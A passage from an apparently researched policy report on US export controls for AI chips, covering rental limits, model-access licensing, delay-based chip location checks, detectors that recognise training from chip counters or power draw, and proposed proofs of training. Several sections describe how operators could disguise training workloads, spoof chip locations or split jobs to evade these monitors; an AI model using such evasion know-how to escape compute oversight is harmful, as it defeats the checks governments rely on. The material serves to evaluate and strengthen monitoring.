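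Monthly totals are not enough to enforce the November rule, which limits how much computing power customers can use at once. A Chinese tenant running 758 H100s all month would use about 546,000 chip-hours. One running 1,500 for half the month would use only 540,000, despite having access to nearly twice the threshold. The auditor would need records showing which chips each customer could use at each moment. Providers generally have these records because their software has to assign the chips, but they may not keep them for long.

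The records are useful only if they name the real customer. A company that wanted 3,000 chips could set up ten subsidiaries with different nominal owners and have each rent 300. An auditor might notice that the ten accounts had the same source of payment or that their jobs always started together. If the subsidiaries used ten different providers, no single auditor would see the pattern. BIS could compare reports from many providers, as tax authorities compare reports from banks, but the rule does not create a system for doing so. Landlords who supply only the building and power have no chip-hours to report, so the audit has to cover whoever operates the servers.

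### Ending a lease

Renting gives regulators an advantage that inspecting sold chips cannot, because the provider can end the rental. In early November 2026 Oracle, the American cloud company, cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. If Tencent had bought those chips and installed them in Shenzhen, the officials could have refused to license any more, but they could not have recovered the ones it already had.

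It is therefore odd that BIS now considers licenses for H200s that Chinese companies will own in China and that nobody in Washington can switch off. The policy is stricter toward Chinese ownership of the same kind of chip in Malaysia, and BIS returned without action applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Southeast Asia. If the companies had leased the chips from an independent operator, that operator could at least have cut off their access.

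Cutting off a tenant prevents only future computation. A model that took five months to train will be on the tenant's own disks well before a typical investigation ends. Operators may also be reluctant to act. DayOne could hardly drop the customer that provides 69 percent of its revenue without endangering its ability to repay its debts, and S&P has warned that lost tenants and lower rents will probably put this kind of pressure on operators in Johor. But Caixin reports that only 0.7 percent of rental data center space there is vacant, so an operator that lost one tenant might soon find another if demand from outside China held up.

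Refusing Chinese tenants altogether would also deprive American officials of a rough measure of how much computing power each company uses, and some of the demand will move to smuggled or Chinese chips. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the rule would slow innovation at Chinese AI companies and be "great news" for Chinese chipmakers. ChinaTalk's model estimates the rule's benefit as a delay in the growth of the computing power available to China for advanced training. By the end of 2028, that delay would be slightly more than a month for every additional 10 percent of China's rented computing power that the rule stops. How much it stops will depend on how many licenses BIS grants and how much tenants can hide, and no one can yet measure either.

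### Access to finished models

Customers can also use an AI model over a network without controlling any chips or having a copy of its weights. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials apparently feared that users could get around the models' safeguards and use them for cyberattacks. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. The company objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Two weeks later the department exempted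 certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos.

Mondaq describes the legal theory as new, since the department treated access to a model as an export after BIS had for years declined to treat access to a computer as one. A model's provider can judge end use better than a company that rents out chips, because it can read its customers' requests, but it may not know who those customers are. According to Hamit, Anthropic had earlier alleged that Moonshot used fake accounts to hold over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but leaves out access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

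## Tests of checking a chip's location by signal delay

The remote access rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent at a data center, so it depends on the chips being there. An inspector can confirm this on the day of a visit, but a signal-delay check could confirm it every day without anyone travelling. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds quickly must be near the sender.

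### From a reply time to a distance

Brass and Aarne described how a signal-delay check could work in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge, such as an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signed challenge. The server checks the signature to make sure that the right chip replied, and records how long the exchange took.

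If the round trip takes t seconds and signals travel at speed v, the greatest possible distance to the chip is

d = v × t / 2

The 2 is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum travels about 300,000 km per second, so

d = 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km

Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there, however good its connection. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 km to its apparent distance, so this delay can never make the chip look nearer than it is.

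A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. In an example from Brass and Aarne, a signal from Seoul took about as long to travel to Shanghai and back (356 milliseconds) as to Bratislava and back (349 milliseconds), although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests in its 2025 survey of the method that a verifier could combine the distances from several servers and compare the result with network data. For export controls, one fast reply may be enough, because a verifier checking a chip in Johor only has to establish that it is near Singapore.

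### Time limits near China

The same 10-millisecond reply is less useful if the server is in Bangkok. Kunming, in southern China, is about 1,300 km from Bangkok and therefore inside the 1,500 km circle. The nearest Chinese territory is only about 830 km away, so to rule out all of China the server needs a reply within

t = 2 × 830 / 300,000 ≈ 0.0055 seconds

or 5.5 milliseconds. The table repeats this calculation for other cities. The last column uses the speed of light in ordinary optical fiber, about 200,000 km per second, which Brass and Aarne use in their examples.

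| Landmark server | Approximate distance to mainland China or Hainan | Time limit at vacuum speed | Time limit at fiber speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,950 km | 13 ms | 19.5 ms |
| Osaka | 960 km | 6.4 ms | 9.6 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 5.5 ms | 8.3 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 0.9 ms | 1.4 ms |

No signal can travel faster than the vacuum limit allows, but many chips in permitted places will fail the test because their signals travel through fiber, which is slower. Chiang Mai, in northern Thailand, is about 580 km from Bangkok, and a signal in fiber needs at least 5.8 milliseconds to go there and back, so a chip in Chiang Mai would set off a false alarm. Brass and Aarne tried the vacuum limit on real network measurements and thought it might fail to clear more than half of the chips in permitted places. The fiber limit would cause fewer false alarms, but it is less secure because radio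 and laser links can be faster than fiber.

In their own example, a signal between data centers in Tokyo and Osaka took about 9.3 milliseconds for the round trip. Assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in fiber, the Tokyo machine must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. Assuming the speed of light in a vacuum raises the limit to 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai. These measurements came from ordinary servers, not AI chips.

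Repeating the test helps when the network is congested, because a single fast reply is enough to show that a chip is within the allowed distance of the server. If the route itself is too long, repetition does not help and the verifier needs a closer server. Vietnam would need particularly good server coverage, since C4ADS found restricted chips passing through it on the way to China.

### Tests on AI chips

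The test supporters mention most often is a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that it used Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centers, so a landmark network might not need its own buildings. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". The public accounts do not give the number of chips, their distances, the size of the errors or how often a chip failed the check despite being where its owner said it was. The demonstration is evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but not that the check is reliable.

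Nvidia has since built its own location-checking software, which measures the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and does not use GPS, according to The Decoder. TechInformed reports that Nvidia planned to enable it first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation features, and was exploring options for older ones. Starting with Blackwell would initially leave out most of the chips smuggled in 2024 if, as Epoch AI assumed, most were older H100s and H200s. Nvidia has published no error or false-alarm rates for the software.

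*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports the most detailed published results, using GPUs rented as an ordinary customer. One run measured the signal delay between a machine in Sofia and 30 locations around the world. Each delay limits how far the machine can be from that location, and the tightest limit was a radius of 3,168 km. The measurements ruled out nine of ten false locations, including Sydney and New York, but not Reykjavik. The paper gives the result as nine of eleven decoys, but its list of eleven includes Sofia itself.

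The researchers got much better results with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. With 168 of these devices, they placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so at fiber speed the chip could be at most 79 km from it. They placed a V100, a much older Nvidia chip, only within 270 km, because the nearest usable device was farther away. Both runs ruled out all eleven false locations.

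An accuracy of 44 km would be good enough even in Hanoi. But the false locations were only points on a map, and nobody moved a chip or tried to disguise its location. The check accepted the true location all three times, but three trials give little evidence about the rate of false alarms. Even if the check wrongly rejected true locations half the time, it would still accept three in a row one time in eight.

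The B200 test also timed a reply from the computer that housed the GPU, not a signed reply from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay identified the chip separately, from tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach its memory. They argue that this "fingerprint" stops an operator from using a computer in one country to reply in place of a chip in another. But it could do so only if the chip produced the fingerprint within the timed reply, which it did not do in this test. They accept that the method is not tamper-proof and describe it as a check for cooperative hosts.

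Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested fingerprints as a replacement for secret keys. They ran a program 20 times on each of 24 rented H200s and compared the results with fingerprints recorded earlier. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent. They did not measure distance, and timing would be difficult because each run took about 2.9 seconds. A verifier could subtract the usual running time, but a variation of just 1 percent would be 29 milliseconds, equivalent to a distance error of 4,350 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. Tee and Happel say tests are still needed to show whether fingerprints stay stable after transport and at different temperatures.

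Nobody has published a field trial in which an operator of AI chips tried to fake the chips' location and a verifier tried to detect the deception. The nearest evidence comes from research on locating other computers. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study in which added delays moved a computer's estimated location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. In a 2021 study, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmark servers could move the estimate by about 700 km.

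The first attack works against methods that estimate the most likely location. It would not work against a rule that accepts only fast replies, because extra delay can only make a chip look farther away. Control of the servers is more serious, since a dishonest server can report any reply time. *GeoFINDR* (2025), which locates rented cloud machines, assumes a dishonest provider with fast private connections. But it also assumes that network delays vary little over time and that the machine can exchange messages with the landmark servers, and a provider that controls the hardware could block those messages.

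A trial would also need to measure the false-alarm rate, because that determines whether officials could use the results. Suppose 3 percent of a million exported chips have gone to China and the check flags all 30,000 of them. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, officials get about 39,700 alarms, three-quarters of them real. If it wrongly flags half, they get 515,000 alarms, only about 6 percent of them real. The false alarms would probably come in clusters, because chips in the same data center share a network connection, so officials might be able to clear thousands of them with one explanation.

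### Cost

Avellar and Grunewald, citing Brass and Aarne, estimate that developing the firmware (the chip's built-in software) would cost under $1 million and that landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The server estimate matches 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, figures that Transformer attributes to IAPS.

Brass and Aarne (2024) are more optimistic and expect several dozen servers at most to be enough, at $2,000 to $6,500 each per year after installation. They estimate that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The larger network would have more servers close to data centers, which should reduce false alarms. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 45 of the H100 servers in the Lui case, so the equipment is cheap compared with the chips it would protect. These estimates exclude the cost of staff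 to investigate the alarms.

### Silent chips, stolen keys and compromised servers

Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method gives no reading until somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it would not detect diversion in transit. The boxed Super Micro servers would have sent nothing to a landmark server during their alleged journey to China, and a smuggler's customer would have no reason to let them respond later.

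The system would therefore have to treat a chip's failure to report as a warning sign. A registry could list every exported chip and the date by which it should first report. Without a deadline, a buyer could claim indefinitely that its chips were still in storage. Officials could follow up on missing reports with a site visit. Some chips would fail to report for innocent reasons, such as an unfinished building, a hardware fault or a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security.

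The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Mulligan (2025) reports in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia puts the key on the die, where it is very difficult to remove. But Tee and Happel note that Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Anyone who extracted a key could make another machine respond as if it were the chip. Extracting keys would be an unattractive way to hide ten thousand chips if each one required specialist laboratory work, but a weakness that exposed many keys at once would be much more damaging.

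The landmark servers need protection too. Servers inside China would locate chips there more precisely, but they would be within reach of Chinese agencies. Brass and Aarne conclude that no delay-based method would reliably locate every chip held by a capable and determined adversary. They still favor delay-based checks because faking a location costs money and occasionally fails. Their argument is strongest for ordinary resellers, who would have to defeat the check on every shipment, and weaker for a government that does not mind being caught.

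### Nvidia's tracking requirement

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software as an optional tool for managing data centers. Tom's Hardware reports that in November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll in order to become official partners. Partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips, so many companies have a strong incentive to agree.

The wider requirement that Nvidia announced on November 30 applies to foreign "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The Fleet Intelligence tool is free. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that Nvidia will use the tool during BIS inspections and has not disclosed penalties for companies that fail to comply.

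A replica would fail such a check, but the result covers only that day, and Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data between visits. The requirement applies to companies that rent out computing power, so a front company could avoid it by describing itself as another kind of business. Nvidia also runs the servers that measure the delay, so BIS would be relying on a company with an interest in finding little diversion. BIS could reduce this problem by running some landmark servers itself or auditing the raw measurements.

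### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later. The original bill called for location verification on export-controlled chips within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as practicable and with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

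The bill does not require signal-delay checks, despite its reputation as a tracking law. The Commerce Department can choose from several options, including location pings and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so operators could prepare for a visit. The objection is sound, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly staged two inspections. If the department chose audits alone, the law would add little to the checks that smugglers have already learned to evade.

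The Senate put the bill into its version of the annual defense authorization act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott agreed to include them in the final package, and he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not passed the package by December 4, but it has passed a defense authorization act every year for half a century.

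### Whether the requirement is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia had already said publicly that sending limited data about a chip's location was technically feasible, Mulligan reports.

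The association is right that nobody has shown how well the method works against a dishonest operator. Its claim that the method is "infeasible" is harder to defend, because Nvidia's own software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Whether that software could meet the bill's standard of "reliable verification" depends on error rates that Nvidia has not released.

Some supporters also have a commercial interest. GeoComply, which co-published *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, sells location-checking technology and could gain customers from a mandate. Happel, who co-wrote the fingerprinting paper, works for the hardware security company TamperSec. The chipmakers opposing the bill have more money at stake, since they would have to pay to comply and could lose sales.

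### New weaknesses and lost trust

Critics worry that a location feature would give attackers a new way into the chip. Some have compared it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for encryption hardware with built-in government access. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location verification, replies that a software update would extend features the chips already have and add no new hardware vulnerabilities. The update could still introduce software vulnerabilities, as any new program can. An outside security review could find some of them, and a narrow program that only signs challenges would be easier to review than one that also reports on the chip's health and inventory.

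The Chinese government has questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia says they contain no "kill switches" or backdoors. Transformer points out that signal-delay checks need neither. This is correct, but buyers may reasonably wonder whether stricter controls will follow. Brass and Aarne themselves discuss "region locking", in which a chip would stop working or slow down if it could not confirm its location. A customer in Malaysia who accepts a location check today cannot be sure that a later US law won't require such a lock. Congress could reduce that fear by prohibiting remote shutdown in the same bill, although it could later repeal the prohibition.

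Opponents say this distrust will drive customers to Chinese suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bill to the strict satellite export controls he voted for in 1998, which encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Those sales are weak evidence about location checks, because American export limits and Chinese import restrictions also affect what Chinese companies can buy. A fall in orders from Malaysia or Thailand after Nvidia's new requirement would be much better evidence.

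Location checks could also increase sales. If a check can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, BIS has less reason to refuse a license for fear that the buyer will send the chip to China. Brass and Aarne use this argument to support replacing restrictions on whole countries, and it is more relevant now that advanced chips going to Malaysia need a license. Exporters would find it more persuasive if BIS promised faster decisions for chips with a working location check.

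### The right place with the wrong tenant

Mulligan reports that Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, responds to the privacy objection by saying that a check would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". That should reassure customers, but it also means that confirming a chip's location doesn't show who is renting it or what they are using it for.

The H200s that BIS has approved for Chinese companies are supposed to be in China, so a location check could at most show that they had left the approved site. It would give the same result whether Tencent used them for a chatbot or rented them to a weapons designer. The Thai servers that Moonshot allegedly used would also have passed the check, because they were in Thailand.

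## Experiments on recognizing what a data center computes

A chip training a language model draws power in a different pattern from one answering a chatbot's users. Someone who measures the pattern can therefore learn something about the workload without reading the customer's program or data. Researchers have tried this with counters built into the chips, with a probe on a power cable, and with simulated readings from a whole-building meter.

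### What a cloud provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues gave the first full account of what cloud providers could check on a government's behalf. They studied providers' privacy policies, interviewed six commercial providers, and found that providers already collect most of the useful signals for their own reasons.

| Signal | Why providers collect it | What it can suggest | Whether a customer can disguise it |
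|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips rented | Setup and billing | Whether a large training run is possible | Hardly at all |
| Hours of use | Billing | The most computation the customer can have done | Hardly at all |
| Power draw | Maintenance | How hard the chips are working, and in what rhythm | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Traffic between servers | Maintenance | Whether the servers are working on one job | Yes, perhaps at a substantial cost |
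| Use of each chip's cores and memory | Tuning the service (some providers only) | What kind of calculation is running | Yes, probably with slower performance |
| Code and data | Providers do not normally collect them | Details of the model and what it learns from | Yes, by encrypting them |

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of examples, work out how to adjust the model, and exchange results before starting the next batch. Their power draw is high while they calculate and drops about once a second, when they exchange results. Inference, or running a finished model, has no shared rhythm when requests arrive at random. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard, Campos and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3 percent of power capacity spare at its peaks, because so many chips peaked together,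 while inference left about 21 percent. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a facility's power draw can also fall from nearly full to 20 or 25 percent within seconds when many chips go idle, then recover just as fast.

Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with little traffic to or from the internet. They suggested that customers declare what they intend to run, that software compare the declaration with signals like these, and that staff look into doubtful cases. At the time, most of the evidence that such software could work came from research on running computer centers efficiently.

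### Tests with honest and disguised jobs

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 training jobs from a research cluster. Each recording contained seven readings from a GPU, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. The jobs used 26 kinds of neural network, and the task was to identify which kind a job used from one minute of readings. The researchers' best random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, was right 93 percent of the time. On the first minute of each job, random forests were right only about 83 percent of the time, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

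The researchers ran these jobs themselves, so they had no reason to disguise them, and every job belonged to one of the 26 known kinds. Many of the 3,430 jobs used several GPUs, so the jobs produced more than 17,000 recordings. If recordings of the same job were in both the training and the test data, the 93 percent figure is too high.

More recent experiments also test attempts to avoid detection. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Rahman and Tajdari read nine standard counters once a second, which does not slow the chip. In 421 of the 867 training runs, they tried to disguise the training as other work. Across all runs, a random forest distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training.

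Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier recognized every disguise it had been trained on. Its detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest unfamiliar disguises, which were designed with knowledge of how it worked. The overall accuracy therefore depends on how many hard cases the researchers chose to include, and a real data center might have more or fewer.

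The counters are also only as trustworthy as the software that reports them. A cloud provider checking a tenant can often rely on its own software, although some tenants rent whole machines and install all the software themselves. A government checking the data center's owner has a bigger problem, because the owner could send false readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would need tamper-resistant hardware in that case.

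An auditor can avoid relying on the owner's software by measuring the electricity directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier, also based on random forests, separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

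The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time until the researchers added a rule that raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The results are strong but come from one chip, and an auditor could hardly attach a probe to every chip in a large data center.

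Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a cheaper setup with one meter for the whole facility. Their software searches for the once-a-second rhythm of training and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

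Of eight disguises tested, only one hid much from the software. The strongest form of that disguise concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but the software still detected 87 percent of the disguised training runs within a day. In a small training experiment, the disguise required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. A company racing to build a leading model might find that too expensive, but a government that cared more about secrecy might accept the expense.

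All the meter readings came from a computer simulation. The researchers based the training part on published measurements, but they wrote the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real readings. Some ordinary inference, such as running a large batch of documents through a finished model, is also rhythmic and could set off the alarm. Equipment that smooths a building's power demand to help the grid could hide the rhythm altogether, unless the inspector put a meter between that equipment and the computers.

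### How many alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose that one job in 1,000 is barred, and that a detector catches 95 percent of barred jobs and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 jobs, 100 are barred:

True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alarms: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

That is about 21 false alarms for each true one. Catching every barred job would lower the ratio only to 20, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would lower it to about one. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the ratio would be about 31. Heim and colleagues had already warned that a 5 percent error rate might be too high, given what can happen to a customer whom a provider wrongly reports to a regulator.

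One remedy is to examine only customers who rent enough chips for a very large job. If one in 20 of their jobs were barred, the same detector would produce two false alarms for every five true ones. But this would miss a small military user who needs only a single eight-chip server.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A test that is wrong 1 percent of the time and runs every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would raise about three false alarms a day at an innocent facility. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from many recordings before raising an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days with no hidden training run, this method raised three false alarms in total. It might do worse at a real facility, because an innocent job that resembles training in one recording will probably resemble it in later ones too.

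### Encrypted and divided work

Many newer processors, including the H100, can keep a customer's code and data encrypted so that even the cloud provider cannot read them. A hospital might want this protection for its patients' records. The provider still knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and can measure the building's electricity use. But if those signals are ambiguous, the provider cannot inspect the program to find out what it computes. The same hardware might let a willing customer prove selected facts about a computation.

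Encryption leaves the size of a job visible, but dividing the job among several providers hides its full size from each one. Heim and colleagues thought this would be difficult for the largest models, because few providers had enough chips and a developer might need more than ten providers. That is less reassuring now that Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, has found in a simulation that developers could divide large training runs among many small sites, though less efficiently.

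Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information to find such jobs, as banks do to find fraud. Providers may be reluctant, since sharing records would give competitors information about their clients and might raise antitrust problems.

A company that owns its chips has no outside provider to observe it. This applies to Tencent and the other Chinese internet companies that BIS has approved to buy H200s. Unless an inspector installed a meter, any readings would come from the buyer.

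### Size, type and purpose

A method that recognizes training accurately may still be inaccurate at recognizing violations. Whether a job breaks a rule can depend on its size, the type of computation, or whose purpose it serves, and the signals are not equally good at revealing these.

A provider can estimate the size of a customer's computation fairly well from its own records, using the same multiplication that gave the capacity of 758 H100s under the remote access rule. If it does not know what share of the chips' peak speed the customer achieved, it can assume 100 percent to get an upper limit. For 1,000 H100s over 30 days, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly three-quarters of what DeepSeek needed to train V3. This total does not show whether the customer ran one large job or a hundred small ones.

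An inspector with only an electricity meter can learn much less about what a data center computes. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the energy that A100 chips use per operation. It varied nearly 25-fold across number formats, and twofold within 16-bit work alone, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. An operator could therefore declare work that might have used a lot of energy, do it with less, and use the remaining energy for undeclared work.

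In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. It fell to 0.059, or about 6 percent of capacity, under the strictest extra conditions the researchers considered, which included rerunning the declared work to measure its energy use. A power meter thus seems better at detecting training than at measuring how much computation has taken place.

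The experiments are most informative about the type of computation, but their categories are broad. None was designed to separate recommendation systems from language models, though BIS's November 2026 exemption depends on that distinction. Even the distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers increasingly improve a model's answers by using more computation after training, and that training and inference may come to look more alike.

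The newer detectors were designed mainly for limits on training large AI models, but export controls also cover other work. A perfect training detector would correctly detect no training if a weapons laboratory simulated the airflow over a warhead, or if a military unit used an already trained DeepSeek model to analyze flight paths.

None of the signals shows whose purpose a job serves. If the hypothetical engineering institute described earlier switched from bridges to warheads, its chips would still solve similar equations. Reading its data might expose the change, because the data would include the warhead's shape. But reading the data would not have revealed the military use of DeepSeek's V3, which came after the model was trained. A provider mostly has to judge purpose by who the customer is and what the customer says it does.

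### Privacy and the case for coarse measurements

Cloud customers entrust providers with trade secrets and personal data, and providers generally promise not to look at them except for maintenance or when the law requires it. Foreign customers may also worry about which government will see the results. Heim and colleagues note that Chinese law requires companies to assist with intelligence work, and that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They warn that strict monitoring in one country could drive customers to providers in other countries, and that smaller providers may struggle with the cost.

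Supporters of monitoring reply that coarse measurements are enough. Rahman and Tajdari say their counters record power, temperature and how busy the chip is, without accessing the model or its data. Heim and colleagues add that a provider could keep the measurements itself and report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds for suspicion. These limits are a good answer to the fear that officials will read private files.

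It is less convincing on trade secrets. Using about nine sets of readings a second, Tang and colleagues identified which of 26 kinds of network was running, and a company might well want to keep its model's design secret. Finer measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals exposed a model's internal structure, and other work in which researchers reconstructed users' text from traces of which parts of a model were active.

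Auditors could reduce this risk by recording less. Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one reading in 256 hardly affected their accuracy, although that still left about 39,000 readings a second. But recording less works only when auditors want to identify a computation's size and type. A government that wanted to know a customer's purpose would have to ask for the code and data, the things customers most want to protect.

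## Proposed proofs of what a chip has computed

A company that refuses to hand over its code and data might still agree to prove a few facts about them. Researchers have designed several ways for a chip or its owner to provide such proofs. They worked mostly with limits on training very large AI models in mind, often under a future treaty, so their designs fit some export control problems much better than others.

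### Snapshots from sampled chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for catching anyone who secretly trains a large model against agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in 2022.) Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Instead of the full snapshot, it could save only a hash, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if any of them changes. The chip's owner would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the program and copies of the weights at different stages.

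An inspector would pick chips at random, read the snapshots of model weights in their logs and ask the owner which declared run each snapshot came from. The inspector would check the answer by repeating parts of that run on a computer that both sides trust and seeing whether the weights matched. A snapshot that fits no declared run would expose a hidden one. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody could build up a large unregistered stock.

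One of Shavit's examples is a model with 280 billion parameters, trained by Chinchilla's recipe on some of 100,000 chips. The recipe calls for about 5.9 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (280 × 10^9) × (5.9 × 10^12) ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 operations.

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run needs about 290,000 chip-days. If the owner finishes it within 30 days, it takes up 9.7 percent of the 3 million chip-days available. The formula for finding missing chips works here too, and for a 90 percent chance of sampling at least one chip from the hidden run it gives

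n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.097) ≈ 23 chips a month.

Shavit's own figure is higher, at 771 chips a year, or about 64 a month. The formula gives that number if the hidden run occupies only about 3.5 percent of the chips' time, as it would on chips nearly three times as fast. A run on faster chips is harder to find because it needs fewer of them.

An inspectorate could manage either number, but only because the run is so large. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 116,000 chip-days, and catching a run of that size in a month would take 59 samples. An inspector would have to sample about a quarter of the 100,000 chips to catch a military unit using eight of them.

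The system also assumes that the register is complete and that owners cannot tamper with the firmware. Shavit lists chips already sold as one of the system's limits. These chips would keep no logs until their owners installed the new firmware, which a smuggler's customer has no reason to do. The paper proposes a design, and no major chipmaker is known to have shipped such firmware.

### Matching a model to its training data

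Shavit's system needs a way to tell a true training record from a forged one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed one that works in many cases. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every item in the dataset, d1 to da, and combines them into a single number called the seed:

seed = H(H(d1), H(d2), …, H(da), r)

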